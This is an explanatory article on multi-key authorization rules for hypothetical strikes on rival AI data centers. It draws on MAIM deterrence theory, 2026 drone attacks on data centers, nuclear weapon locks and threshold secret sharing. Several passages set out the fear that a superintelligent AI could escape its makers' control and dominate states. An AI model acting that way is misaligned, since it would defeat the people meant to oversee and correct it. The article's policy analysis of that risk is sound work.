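# Multi-key authorization for strikes on foreign AI data centers

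## Strikes on AI data centers and the idea of a multi-key rule

Under multi-key authorization, an attack can go ahead only if several people or bodies, each free to refuse, consent to it. Armed forces have long used versions of this rule for nuclear weapons. Applying it to AI is newer and so far hypothetical. Some strategists expect states to sabotage or even bomb a rival's data centers to keep the rival from building an AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else, and some think states should announce in advance that they will. A multi-key rule would divide the decision to attack among several leaders or governments instead of leaving it to one.

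### Training runs and why a rival might fear one

A large AI model starts as a long list of more or less random numbers. To train it, a developer runs software that feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the numbers to reduce that error, repeating the process for weeks or months. The tuned numbers, called the model's weights, are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can copy and run the model. A frontier training run aims to produce a model about as capable as any in existence, or more so.

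Training an advanced AI model is too much work for one machine, so developers split it over many chips (graphics processors, or GPUs). The chips have to exchange results constantly, which is the main reason developers pack them close together. The Modern War Institute, a research center at the US military academy at West Point, puts some training clusters at over 100,000 GPUs and expects that a single training run could soon draw up to a gigawatt, enough to power a city. The chips also need elaborate cooling and a grid connection. The connection can take years to secure in parts of the United States, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate that the biggest American technology companies will spend roughly $670 billion on computing clusters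 in 2026, about 2 percent of US GDP.

A project of that size is hard to hide, but it is easier to hide what the chips inside are doing. The same building can train a new model or run a finished one for customers, which is called inference. Brookings notes that inference and routine research seem to take up a growing share of the computing. So a satellite photograph of a large data center is not evidence of a training run, let alone an alarming one.

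Foreign governments may fear two kinds of system that developers hope to build: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across a wide range of tasks, and superintelligence, which would exceed them in every strategically important domain. If one state built such a system first and kept control of it, its rivals might never be able to catch up militarily or economically. If the state lost control, the system could endanger everyone, including its maker. The two dangers are linked because an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces is also one that its makers might be unable to stop.

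In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, disputes the first fear, arguing that AGI would not by itself give a state geopolitical dominance. The state would need to apply it to particular valuable tasks at a tolerable cost, and sometimes that would not work. But a government deciding whether to attack acts on what it believes, right or wrong, so a *dangerous training run* means a run that the threatening state believes could produce an AI able to dominate rivals or escape control.

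### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* based a theory of deterrence on this fear. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper describes *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), a regime in which a state that seeks AI dominance expects its rivals to sabotage the project. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed itself.

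Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a hurried race endangers every state, whether the leader controls its AI or loses control of it. They expect states that feel threatened to try to protect themselves by threatening to disrupt the project. The threat is believable because AI projects depend on large, exposed facilities, and a government that expects to lose its investment to sabotage has less reason to start such a project. They meant this partly as a description, because they thought the great powers were already drifting into such a standoff and that the sensible course was to stabilize it.

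They arranged the possible responses as an escalation ladder, from espionage through covert sabotage, overt cyberattack and kinetic attack (physical destruction) to broader hostilities that extend beyond the AI project. They expected that kinetic attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also wanted each side's readiness to act to be common knowledge, so that nobody would mistake sabotage for the start of a general war.

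A multi-key rule matters mainly for the middle steps of this ladder, which are covert sabotage, overt cyberattack and kinetic attack. Espionage supplies the evidence keyholders would use to decide, and hardly any government would put it to a vote. Once broader hostilities begin, the states are at war and their ordinary command arrangements take over.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in a way that matters to the case for requiring multiple keys. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that has landed or that sensors show on its way, but an attack under MAIM would have to come before the event it is meant to prevent. The attacker would have to judge what a cluster's owners are using it for and what the finished model could do, and could be wrong about either. Critics have other objections too, and Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates the whole argument as three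 claims and two conclusions to test it.

### Data centers as targets in 2026

Air strikes on data centers were still hypothetical when *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared. In the first days of March 2026, after the United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran, Iran's Revolutionary Guards retaliated in part with drone attacks on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the attacks damaged two sites in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, and knocked out banking, payment and delivery services across the region. The Intercept (2026) called it the first deliberate attack on private data centers in military history.

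Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was meant to identify the role such centers play in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The US military does run some of its workloads on AWS, including intelligence uses of the AI model Claude, though Kahn could not establish whether the strikes had affected any of them. A missile, apparently American or Israeli, also struck a data center of the state-run Bank Sepah in Tehran on March 11, according to Georgia Tech. Georgia Tech also lists another drone strike on an Amazon site in Bahrain on April 1 and an Iranian claim to have attacked an Oracle data center in Dubai the next day.

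Russia and Ukraine also struck each other's data centers in the autumn. In October, Ukrainian drones took out three that belong to Yandex, the Russian internet conglomerate, and Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around cities. The following week, Ukraine hit a data center under construction for Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Connor Martin describes the attacks in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

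All of these attacks took place during wars. The attackers were already fighting the sites' owners or the owners' allies, and they cited retaliation and the sites' military usefulness as their reasons. None of them was trying to stop a training run. Martin expects the Yandex strikes to have minimal effect on the global AI race, since one Russian university estimates that Russia is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. The attacks are weak precedents for MAIM because they don't show whether a state at peace would bomb a nuclear-armed rival over an AI system.

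The strikes are better evidence of how vulnerable data centers are. Data centers are large, immobile and slow to replace. Brookings judges that the available protections (reinforced buildings, underground halls and air defenses) are expensive and may fail against a sustained swarm of cheap drones. The buildings that Ukraine hit housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which used American-designed Nvidia A100 chips that Russia will struggle to replace.

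It is less clear whether destroying the building would stop the *project*. In September AWS concluded that it could not restore the data and resources held only at two of the Gulf sites, but most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or from copies of data they could still reach. A training run could presumably be resumed in a similar way. Developers routinely save half-trained weights, and a developer that kept copies elsewhere would lose chips and time but not the work done so far.

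According to the Council on Foreign Relations piece, two of the three sites in the Yandex case handled both everyday cloud services and AI work, and the immediate victims were people trying to pay for things. An attack on a mixed site would cause this kind of harm even if the attacker were right about the training run, and if the attacker were wrong, no benefit would offset it.

### What Stokes recommended

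By late summer 2026, the idea of attacking a rival's AI project in peacetime had reached CNAS, a mainstream Washington think tank. Stokes, who was a national security official in the Obama administration, published *Superpowers and AGI* there on August 27. He takes no position on whether AGI is coming, but assumes for the analysis that it is imminent or already here and asks what the United States and China would do. One of the report's nine recommendations is that Washington hold a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to keep China from building AGI.

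The headlines went further than that. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) and Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026) both emphasized military action, and there was some basis for this. Wilkins quotes Stokes as writing that a state that has fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and that data centers "can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes also asked the government to consider whether preventive strikes were feasible before China had AGI, and to weigh the risk that they would lead to a general war. This is a request to study strikes, which falls well short of a call to carry them out.

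At an online event in early September, he urged the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. Under a multi-key rule, every keyholder would have to decide what evidence they needed before consenting. He also warns in the report that AGI may not emerge discretely or observably. There might be no identifiable day on which the danger begins, and so no obvious moment to ask for consent. None of the nine recommendations deals with whose consent a strike would need.

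The proposal drew angry replies. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group in Washington, called it the height of recklessness to strike data centers over what they might or might not do in future. Hu Xijin, a former chief editor of a Chinese state newspaper, threatened that China would answer an attack on its data centers with missiles against the American mainland, according to SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*, a Taiwanese news report. Hu no longer runs the paper and his threat is not official policy, but it gives an idea of what could follow a mistaken strike.

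### Keys, keyholders and k-of-n rules

A state may prepare such an attack anyway. Its *strike package* is the prepared attack on a given target, by cyber or physical means, together with the forces, access and plan. A *key* is a consent required to use the strike package. A lock or missing code can make the attack impossible without that consent, but if only a law or agreement requires it, a determined leader could break the rule. A *keyholder* is the person, office, state or body that gives or withholds a key.

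A *k-of-n rule* says how many keys are enough: there are *n* keyholders, and any *k* of them suffice. Under a 2-of-3 rule, two consents release the strike package whatever the third keyholder thinks. When *k* equals *n*, every keyholder has a veto. It takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals to block a strike, because that many leave only *k* − 1 possible consents, one too few. With five keyholders the main options look like this:

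| Rule | Consents needed to strike | Refusals needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 |

The two columns always add up to *n* + 1, here six, so each extra consent required for a strike reduces the number of refusals needed to block it by one, whatever the value of *k*. Failing to respond also counts as refusing, so a keyholder who is asleep, out of contact or dead has the same effect as one who has studied the evidence and disagrees.

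A plain k-of-n rule treats all keys as interchangeable, but governments probably would not. A president would be very unlikely to accept a 3-of-5 rule under which three other people could attack a foreign country over the president's objection. A more plausible rule would require the president's key plus a threshold of others, for example any two of three further keyholders. The president could then block a strike alone, but blocking one without the president would take refusals from two of the other three.

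Who the others should be is the main design choice. The candidates fall into three groups:

- officials of the striking state, such as cabinet members, intelligence chiefs or legislators;
- allied governments;
- international bodies and rival states, possibly including the state whose data center is the target.

The last group sounds far-fetched, though one draft treaty on superintelligence already provides for strikes on those who break it.

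As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full multi-key scheme for attacks on AI data centers, one that names the keyholders, sets the threshold and says what each key would lock. The parts exist separately. Nuclear forces use locks and two-person procedures, alliances have managed weapons that two governments control together, and cryptographers know how to split a digital authorization so that no single holder can use it. Any judgment about a combined scheme has to rely on how these parts have worked elsewhere and on reasoning about how they would fit together.

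That judgment depends on two questions. One is whether added keys would prevent *mistaken strikes*, attacks on a site where no dangerous training run was under way. A state may have decided which runs it could not tolerate and still be wrong that one is under way in a particular building. More keyholders mean more chances for someone to notice the error, provided they do not all rely on the same faulty report.

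The other question is whether the keys would weaken the threat. MAIM is supposed to work by making a rival expect sabotage, but a rival facing five keyholders may think it can prevent a strike by persuading, frightening or delaying only a few of them. If it goes ahead and is right, the result is a *missed strike*, which is a failure to attack when a dangerous training run was under way and the rule was meant to allow an attack.

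## What a key can lock: the order, the weapon or the access it needs

Whether extra keys prevent mistaken strikes or weaken the threat depends first on whether they can stop a strike. If the requirement that three ministers agree existed only in law, the air force could still drop the bombs after one of them refused.

Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, distinguish *authority*, the legal or political right to order the use of a weapon, from *ability*, the physical means to make it work. In most nuclear-armed states, and perhaps all of them, authority sits much higher in the chain of command than ability. For example, the US president may order a launch but has no missile to hand, while the crew in a launch bunker has missiles but no right to decide whether to launch them.

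The political scientist Peter Feaver used the term "always/never dilemma" for the problem of ensuring that nuclear weapons always launch when a legitimate authority orders it and never otherwise. Nuclear locks mostly serve the "never" requirement. That requirement usually wouldn't rule out a mistaken strike on a data center, because a leader with full authority could order the strike, every officer could follow procedure, and the weapons could work as designed.

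### Dividing the ability to launch

The simplest way to divide ability is the *two-person rule*, under which no one may perform a critical act alone. The US Department of Energy (2009) prohibits any lone individual from having unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* also requires each person to know the task well enough to notice an incorrect or unauthorized action, so a guard who could not tell arming from maintenance would not count.

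States apply the two-person rule in different ways. Lewis and Tertrais describe some versions that require two people to act simultaneously or enter separate parts of a code, and others that require a second official to be present to verify the order. A state can also run separate chains of command for launchers and warheads. Every nuclear-armed state claims to require two people at some point, except North Korea, about which little is known.

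A *permissive action link* (PAL) is a device in or attached to a nuclear weapon system that blocks arming or launching until someone enters the right code. It divides the ability to use the weapon between the people who hold it and the people who hold the code. A crew may have the bomb, the aircraft and the training, and still be unable to arm the bomb until they receive the code from elsewhere.

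This enabling code differs from an authentication code, which only proves that the person giving an order is entitled to give it. The codes that follow the US president around are for authentication. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, points out that the famous briefcase holds no PAL codes. An American launch divides up roughly as follows:

| Step | Who acts | What they supply | What stays blocked without it |
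|---|---|---|---|
| Order | President | A choice of attack and a code that proves identity | The command center has no valid order to pass on |
| Transmission | Military command center | A coded message to the forces | Missile, submarine and bomber crews lack a code they need |
| Launch of a land-based missile | Two officers at a console | One key each | The missile stays in its silo |
| Arming, on weapons with a PAL | The crew | The PAL code | The warhead cannot arm |

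Only the first step involves deciding whether to attack. The people at the later steps check that the order is genuine, and their training gives them no role in judging whether it is wise. Knight-Boyle (2025) explains in *All the King's Weapons* that the president need not consult anyone and can order a launch even if every adviser in the room objects.

A rule that depends on people paying attention can also lapse without anyone choosing to break it. Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter from a security engineering textbook, describes how a US bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana in 2007 with six live nuclear warheads that everyone took for dummies. Handlers had worked from an out-of-date schedule. The ground crew had not looked through the glass portholes that would have shown which warheads were real, nobody at the control center had checked the identification numbers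 the driver called in, and the navigator had not inspected the wing carrying the live missiles. The airmen had replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist of their own, and none of the checks that should have worked as separate keys stopped the flight.

One argument for hardware is that a code lock doesn't depend on a guard staying alert. The Soviet Union relied on people instead. According to Bellovin, it declined an American offer of PAL technology in 1971, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people", with the military, the KGB and a political officer sharing control.

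### American bombs on allied runways

PALs came out of a dispute about who really controlled American weapons in Europe. By the early 1960s the United States had dispersed about 7,000 nuclear weapons to NATO commands, some of them mounted on allied aircraft. Anderson quotes Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, describing what American visitors saw in Germany and Turkey. A loaded aircraft stood on alert with a foreign pilot in the cockpit, and the only sign of US control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the sentry in Germany said he would shoot the pilot if he took off without permission, Harold Agnew, an American weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

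The pilot in this scene had most of the ability to use the weapon, but all of the authority belonged to the United States. Kennedy responded with the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160* (1962), dated June 6, which committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon that it had sent or would send to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held it. The memorandum came four months before the Cuban missile crisis, although Anderson presents it as a response to the crisis.

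Wiesner had reviewed the options for Kennedy in a memo of May 29. He listed four things a lock might be for, each technically harder than the one before:

- stopping a single deranged person;
- meeting the legal and political requirements of US control;
- preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat;
- making the weapons useless to a group or foreign power that seized them.

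He expected the available equipment would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter unauthorized use by the forces holding the weapons. Full protection against seizure would need further development. He estimated the cost of five programs, ranging from locks for only the most critical allied weapons to locks for everything sent to the European theater. Kennedy chose the widest, which would cost about $23 million in total and was due to be fully installed in August 1964.

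Bellovin says distrust of allies was the original motivation for the locks. Anderson says the government presented the policy to Congress that way, but that the danger of a rogue American officer was first on Wiesner's list. Wiesner's memo does put the deranged individual first, but it ranks the purposes by technical difficulty, so the order is little evidence of what worried him most. Kennedy also decided to lock the weapons of US forces, which is better evidence that allies were not the only concern.

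The American military strongly opposed the locks. Officers resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted and feared that a lock might keep a weapon from working when they needed it. According to Bellovin, the generals accepted the locks once they realized they could place locked weapons closer to the front, because Soviet troops who captured one could not use it.

Installation was slow. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the NATO program top priority, but by August the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) was deferring a decision on PALs for the main land-based missile until a feasibility report was ready. Some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PAL in 1974, and half of all PALs in 1981 were still mechanical combination locks. Submarines came last. Knight-Boyle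 notes that until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting a coded control device to submarine missiles, crews that had lost contact with the national command could technically still launch them.

One government took 35 years to put locks on its own weapons, with the president's backing from the start. Two governments trying to lock each other's weapons would also have to agree on the design and inspect the result.

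### The owner keeps the code

A PAL restrains custodians and thieves, but not the government that owns the weapon and holds the code. Wiesner acknowledged that the numbers could be held at any level of command, and that in an emergency headquarters could give them to the American officer guarding the weapon, restoring the readiness and control that existed before the lock was installed. The amount of restraint therefore depends on where the government chooses to keep the numbers, and it can change that choice as quickly as it can send a message. All the holders Wiesner considered were inside the American chain of command.

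PALs do what Kennedy wanted by ensuring that a nuclear weapon works only on the president's orders. The Pentagon's policy on controlling the use of nuclear weapons names the president as the sole authority for employing them and requires measures against unauthorized use. These provisions are compatible. PALs suit that purpose, but because they concentrate control in the president's office, they are a poor model for a rule meant to restrain that office.

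The conditions built into American warheads show the same limit. Anderson summarizes them as authorization, environment and intent. The national command must have authorized the use, the weapon must have sensed the physical conditions of its delivery, such as the acceleration of an artillery shell, and the officer in command must have given an unambiguous instruction. A sensor can confirm that a shell has left the gun but not that the war is real, and no sensor on a missile could confirm that the target building contains a dangerous training run. Someone has to judge that before release, so a key meant to prevent mistaken strikes has to belong to a person or body that can see the evidence and is free to refuse.

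### Four stages of a strike package

Such keyholders could refuse at several points in an attack on a data center. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists the functions of American nuclear command as managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces, which includes stopping an operation as well as executing it. A strike on a data center is a smaller operation but follows a similar sequence: the state prepares access, approves the target, releases the attack and may still be able to recall it.

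*Preparing access* means getting forces, information and, for a cyberattack, a foothold in the relevant networks. A legislature could require its consent for this preparation or refuse to fund it. This legal key would not physically prevent a determined executive from using forces it already has. A lock is possible only where the preparation needs something the state does not own, such as a foreign base or a partner's intelligence about the site.

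*Approving the target* is a decision on paper, so the natural key is a signature. A state could give the signature some force by issuing authentication codes to several officials and telling its military units to ignore any order that arrives without enough of the codes. A leader would then have to obtain the codes or persuade the units to act without them. But the units still work for the leader and may agree to do so. Lewis and Tertrais expect military personnel to follow even an order to use nuclear weapons in the vast majority of cases, and an order to hit a building with conventional missiles would probably meet less resistance.

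Approvals also become outdated. American nuclear planners revise their strike options continually, and Knight-Boyle gives the example of removing Russian missile silos from a plan after Russia dismantles them. Silos can be identified by sight, but a data center looks the same whether it is used for training or inference, so an approval given in March may describe a different target in June. The obvious remedy is to have approvals expire, so that the keyholders have to consent again.

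Consent in advance is riskier still. In 1959, President Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain commanders use nuclear weapons in response to a major attack if they could not reach him in time. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned in January 1961 that these instructions could allow a subordinate facing substantial Russian military action to start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative. Later presidents narrowed these permissions and eventually withdrew them. A keyholder who approved a strike on any data center that met a written description would be delegating in much the same way, because whoever judged that a site fit the description would make the real decision.

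*Releasing the attack* is the step a PAL would lock. Engineers could presumably build a coded lock into a cruise missile or a cyber tool, but the state that owns the weapon has its own engineers, who could remove the lock, and many other weapons it could use instead. Nuclear weapons are scarce, and governments keep each one under special custody, but a lock meant to stop a conventional attack on a data center would have to be on every missile, bomb and drone that could reach the building. Drones like those Iran sent against Amazon's sites are among the hardest weapons to lock.

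*Recalling the attack* depends mostly on what is already under way. Aircraft can turn back, and some modern missiles accept new instructions in flight, but many missiles cannot be recalled. Operators can withdraw a cyber tool before it acts, but they cannot undo the damage afterwards. Some American nuclear weapons have a command disablement system, which lets a person deliberately ruin essential parts of the warhead without setting it off. A comparable device could make a strike package unusable if the keyholders changed their minds before launch.

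The threshold for recall can differ from the threshold for release. Suppose a state needs consent from three of five keyholders to send its aircraft, but any one of the five can recall them. Each keyholder can then veto the strike until the aircraft reach the target, so the 3-of-5 rule becomes a 5-of-5 rule for that period. To keep the 3-of-5 rule throughout, the state would have to require three refusals for a recall.

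### When a second party's key binds

The striking state owns the missiles, employs the crews and can rewrite its own procedures. A second party's key therefore binds only if that party controls something the attack needs. The main candidates are these:

| What the second party controls | What its refusal can stop | What the striking state may still have |
|---|---|---|
| A base | Operations that depend on that base | Forces at home, at sea or in other countries |
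| Airspace | Flights that need to cross it | Other routes |
| Intelligence | An attack that cannot identify its target without it | Its own sources, or weaker evidence |
| Network access | A cyberattack that depends on that access | A physical attack |

A refusal blocks the strike completely only when every usable route depends on something the refuser controls. Suppose two allies each host a base from which a state could attack, and the three governments have agreed that both allies must consent. The agreement sets a 2-of-2 rule, but the physical constraint is only 1-of-2, because the state can fly from the base of whichever ally is willing. If the state also has a submarine within range, it can attack without either base, and both allies' keys depend on the state keeping the agreement.

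The items in the table also differ in how long a key stays effective. A host government can close a base as late as the morning of the attack, but an intelligence partner's key has little effect once it has shared the intelligence, because it cannot take it back. Withholding intelligence can also raise the risk of a mistaken strike, because the striking state may go ahead with worse evidence.

A base may be a weaker key than it looks when the forces on it belong to another country. In 1952 Britain sought an explicit assurance that the United States would not launch nuclear strikes from British bases without British consent. Washington agreed only that using the bases in an emergency would be a joint decision "in light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". Knight-Boyle reads this as an escape clause that left President Truman free to act alone. The dual-key arrangement was stronger,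 because each government held part of what the weapon needed to work.

If the second party controls nothing the strike needs, its key is a legal or political promise. That promise can still restrain a leader, who may face resignations, prosecution or the loss of an ally for breaking a published rule. Officers who know the rule also have a reason to question an order that ignores it. Lewis and Tertrais mention an American submarine captain who said he would insist on confirmation and a justification before obeying a launch order in peacetime. But the penalties for breaking a promise come afterward, and a leader who believes a rival is weeks away from permanent dominance may not be deterred by them.

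### Covert sabotage and the late key

Covert sabotage is probably the first step of the MAIM ladder that a state would try, and it is also the hardest to lock. Unlike a missile strike, it usually has no clear moment of release. Someone has to gain access to a network, a supplier or a person long before anyone decides whether to use that access, so a key required only at the final stage would not control the earlier work.

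Spying and sabotage can begin with the same intrusion. Operatives can break in to gather evidence for the keyholders without needing their consent, and may then already be close to being able to do damage. A rival that finds the intrusion can't easily tell which they intend, and may treat it as the start of an attack. It would be hard to prove to the rival that three of five keyholders had not yet consented, and knowing this would not reassure it much.

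The target may also cut off the saboteur's access without knowing it, by replacing equipment, changing its software or dismissing an employee, and months of work would be lost. Officials who have the access will want to use it before it disappears, and they can pressure the keyholders by arguing that refusing now means losing the option. The pressure is worse if, as Stokes warned, AGI arrives at no identifiable moment, because the keyholders may never see a better time to decide.

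An earlier key would have to cover the point at which spying turns into preparation for damage. One possible arrangement borrows from the states that keep launchers and warheads under separate chains of command. An intelligence service could hold the access and use it only to watch, while another organization held the means of doing harm, and combining the two would require the keyholders' consent. The rule would still depend on the services' honesty, since both would belong to the same state and work in secret, and an outside keyholder would struggle to verify the separation. It would also be slower, which matters if the access might be lost at short notice.

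Some sabotage would escape even this. If operatives plan to corrupt a project's results slowly, so that its owners blame their own engineering, the damage begins as soon as the sabotage is in place. The keyholders would have to consent before then, when the state may know very little about what the project is building.

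## Threshold cryptography and jointly held off-switches

If a strike package has a coded lock, anyone who knows the whole code can open it. A government that wants to require several people's consent would get weak protection from giving each of them a piece of the code, because someone with half of a twelve-digit code has only six digits left to guess. *Threshold cryptography* is a set of methods for splitting a secret, or the power to sign a message, so that at least a set number of holders must act together to use it. In the best of these methods, a group that is one holder short knows no more about the secret than a stranger does.

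### Shamir's secret sharing

Ordinary locks can enforce a k-of-n rule, but clumsily. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) described a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. Each group of five must lack the key to a different lock, and there are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist carries 252 keys.

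Adi Shamir, a cryptographer then at MIT, used a line on a graph instead of locks. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. Any two other points on the line determine it and so reveal the secret, but one alone does not, because lines of any slope can pass through it.

Here is a 2-of-3 example in arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after division by 11, so that 13 becomes 2 and −5 becomes 6. The secret is 7. Whoever sets up the scheme (the dealer) picks a slope at random from 0 to 10, say 3, which gives the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. Each keyholder gets one point on it:

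- keyholder 1 gets f(1) = 10;
- keyholder 2 gets f(2) = 13, which becomes 2;
- keyholder 3 gets f(3) = 16, which becomes 5.

Suppose keyholders 1 and 3 consent. From x = 1 to x = 3, the line changes by 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11. The slope is therefore 6 / 2 = 3, and the height at x = 0 is 10 − 3 = 7.

Keyholder 1 alone knows only that the secret and the slope add to 10. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on through all eleven possibilities. The dealer was equally likely to pick any slope, so every secret is still equally likely. With ordinary arithmetic, keyholder 2 would hold 13, which is the secret plus twice a whole number, and could tell that the secret was odd.

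A higher threshold needs a curve instead of a line. Three points determine a parabola, four determine a cubic, and so on. Real schemes also use a prime far larger than 11, because a random guess at this secret would be right one time in eleven.

Shamir recommended making *n* equal to 2*k* − 1, as in a 3-of-5 rule. If two of the five shares are lost and thieves copy two of the other three, the remaining holders can still recover the secret but the thieves cannot. He thought the method suited groups of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests". He warned that giving every member a veto could paralyze such a group, and suggested choosing *k* so that a large enough majority could act and a large enough minority could block action.

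### Building a compound rule

Shamir's scheme can give some people more weight than others by giving them more shares. The rule that seemed most plausible for a president, which requires the president's key plus any two of three others, is a 4-of-5 scheme in which the president holds two shares and the others hold one each. The three others together have only three shares, as do the president and any one of them.

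Weights do not work for every rule. Suppose a strike needs two of three domestic officials and one of two allies, with equal weights for all officials and equal weights for both allies. Two officials and an ally must reach the threshold while three officials must fall short, so an ally has to weigh more than an official. But one official and two allies must fall short too, which requires an official to weigh more than an ally, so no set of weights can implement this rule.

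The solution is to split the secret into two parts that add up to it and share each part separately. To split 7, the dealer picks a random number, say 8, as the domestic part. The allied part must then be 10, because 8 + 10 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. The dealer shares the 8 among the officials along a new line, 8 + 5x, which gives them 2, 7 and 1. Any two officials can recover the 8. Since either ally is enough, both allies receive the 10.

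If all three officials conspire, they learn only the 8, since the allied part could be any number from 0 to 10. The allies are in the same position with their 10. Including a third group, such as the leaders of a legislature, would only require adding a third part to the sum.

The 1-of-2 rule for the allies has two drawbacks, because both hold the same number. A spy needs to steal it from only one of them, and nobody can tell from the number which ally supplied it.

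### Shared control at Sandia

Much of the early work on such rules came from the American nuclear weapons program. *Nuclear Command and Control* explains that from the late 1970s, officials worried that a Soviet strike on the national leadership could leave the arsenal intact but useless, because nobody alive would have the codes. Secret sharing offered a backup in which combinations of officers could arm a weapon together. It was therefore partly meant to make launching easier after the leadership had died, though the same mathematics can also be used to tighten control.

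Gustavus Simmons, who led cryptographic work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory, extended these schemes. In *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, Simmons (1990) treated k-of-n schemes as a generalization of the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, and argued that real organizations need more than a simple count. In a *multilevel* scheme, people of higher rank count for more. A bank vault might open for any two vice presidents, any three senior tellers, or one vice president and two senior tellers. Shamir had handled rank by giving senior people more shares. Simmons objected that this left the most important people with the most secret material to protect, and he designed schemes in which everyone holds the same amount.

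Simmons called rules like the one for officials and allies *compartmented*. In his example, a treaty might require two members of a Russian control team and two members of an American team to agree before anyone could take some controlled action, which he did not specify. However many Russians agreed, nothing would happen without two Americans. His later paper *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* added that each country could choose its own internal rule for giving consent. One country could use two people and its treaty partner a whole hierarchy, and neither would need to approve the other's arrangement.

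The later paper also describes a missile battery with twelve officers. In peacetime, the higher commander wants the officers to be unable to launch even if all twelve cooperate. In a crisis, the commander wants any two of them to be able to launch, in case headquarters is destroyed. Simmons's solution was to give the officers their shares in advance but require one more share, which the commander keeps and sends only when the alert level rises. Most of the distribution then happens in calm conditions, by courier if necessary, and only one short message has to get through in a crisis.

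Simmons showed that one set of private shares can reveal different secrets depending on which activating share is sent, so a commander could release selected missiles and leave the others locked. A government could adapt this scheme to data centers by giving keyholders their shares long before any alarm and keeping an activating share for each strike package. Keyholders who agreed to disable one site's cooling system would not also unlock an attack on a different site.

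Standing down is harder, because people cannot unlearn a code. Simmons suggested changing the codes automatically, perhaps every day, or having the missile's controller hold a list of codes and move to the next one when it receives a recall. The controller would then produce a number that only a properly executed recall could generate, and the battery would send the number to headquarters as proof.

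He also noted that a secret long enough to be safe looks like a random string of at least twelve letters and digits, which most people can't remember. In practice a keyholder's share would probably be stored on a card or another device, and anyone who stole and unlocked it could consent in the keyholder's place.

### Signing without assembling the key

Plain secret sharing is weak for this purpose because combining enough keyholders' shares reconstructs the full secret somewhere, and whoever sees it can use it again. In Shamir's example, a company's check-signing machine assembles the signature key from three executives' cards, and the executives have to trust the machine to destroy its copy afterward.

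A *threshold signature* avoids this step. An ordinary digital signature uses a private key to sign a message and a matching public key to check it. With a threshold signature, each keyholder uses a share of the private key to compute a piece of the signature on one particular message. The pieces combine into a valid signature without anyone assembling the key.

Schnorr signatures, a widely used type, show how this is possible. Let the private key be 7, shared along the same line as before. Keyholders 1 and 3 could recover it by multiplying their shares by 7 and 5 and adding the results (the multipliers depend on which two take part). Modulo 11, keyholder 1's product is 7 × 10 = 70, which is 4, and keyholder 3's is 5 × 5 = 25, which is 3. These add up to the key, 7, but each keyholder keeps their own product secret.

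Instead, both compute a number from the text of the message, say 2. Each multiplies their own product by this number and adds a random mask that they use only once. With masks of 5 and 9, keyholder 1 publishes 5 + 2 × 4 = 13, which is 2 modulo 11, and keyholder 3 publishes 9 + 2 × 3 = 15, or 4. Their sum, 6, is the main part of the signature. Someone with the whole key, 7, and the combined mask, 14 or 3, would get the same result, since 3 + 2 × 7 = 17, or 6. Real protocols use numbers more than seventy digits long and add protection against keyholders who cheat.

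Because the number 2 came from the text of the message, the published pieces are useless for a different message. An authorization could name one strike package, one target, the permitted means of attack, and a start and end time, and changing any of these would make the signature invalid. It would also need a serial number so that nobody could use it twice. The weapon or its launcher would have to check these terms, using a clock and a record of used serial numbers. Someone who could set the clock back could revive an expired authorization.

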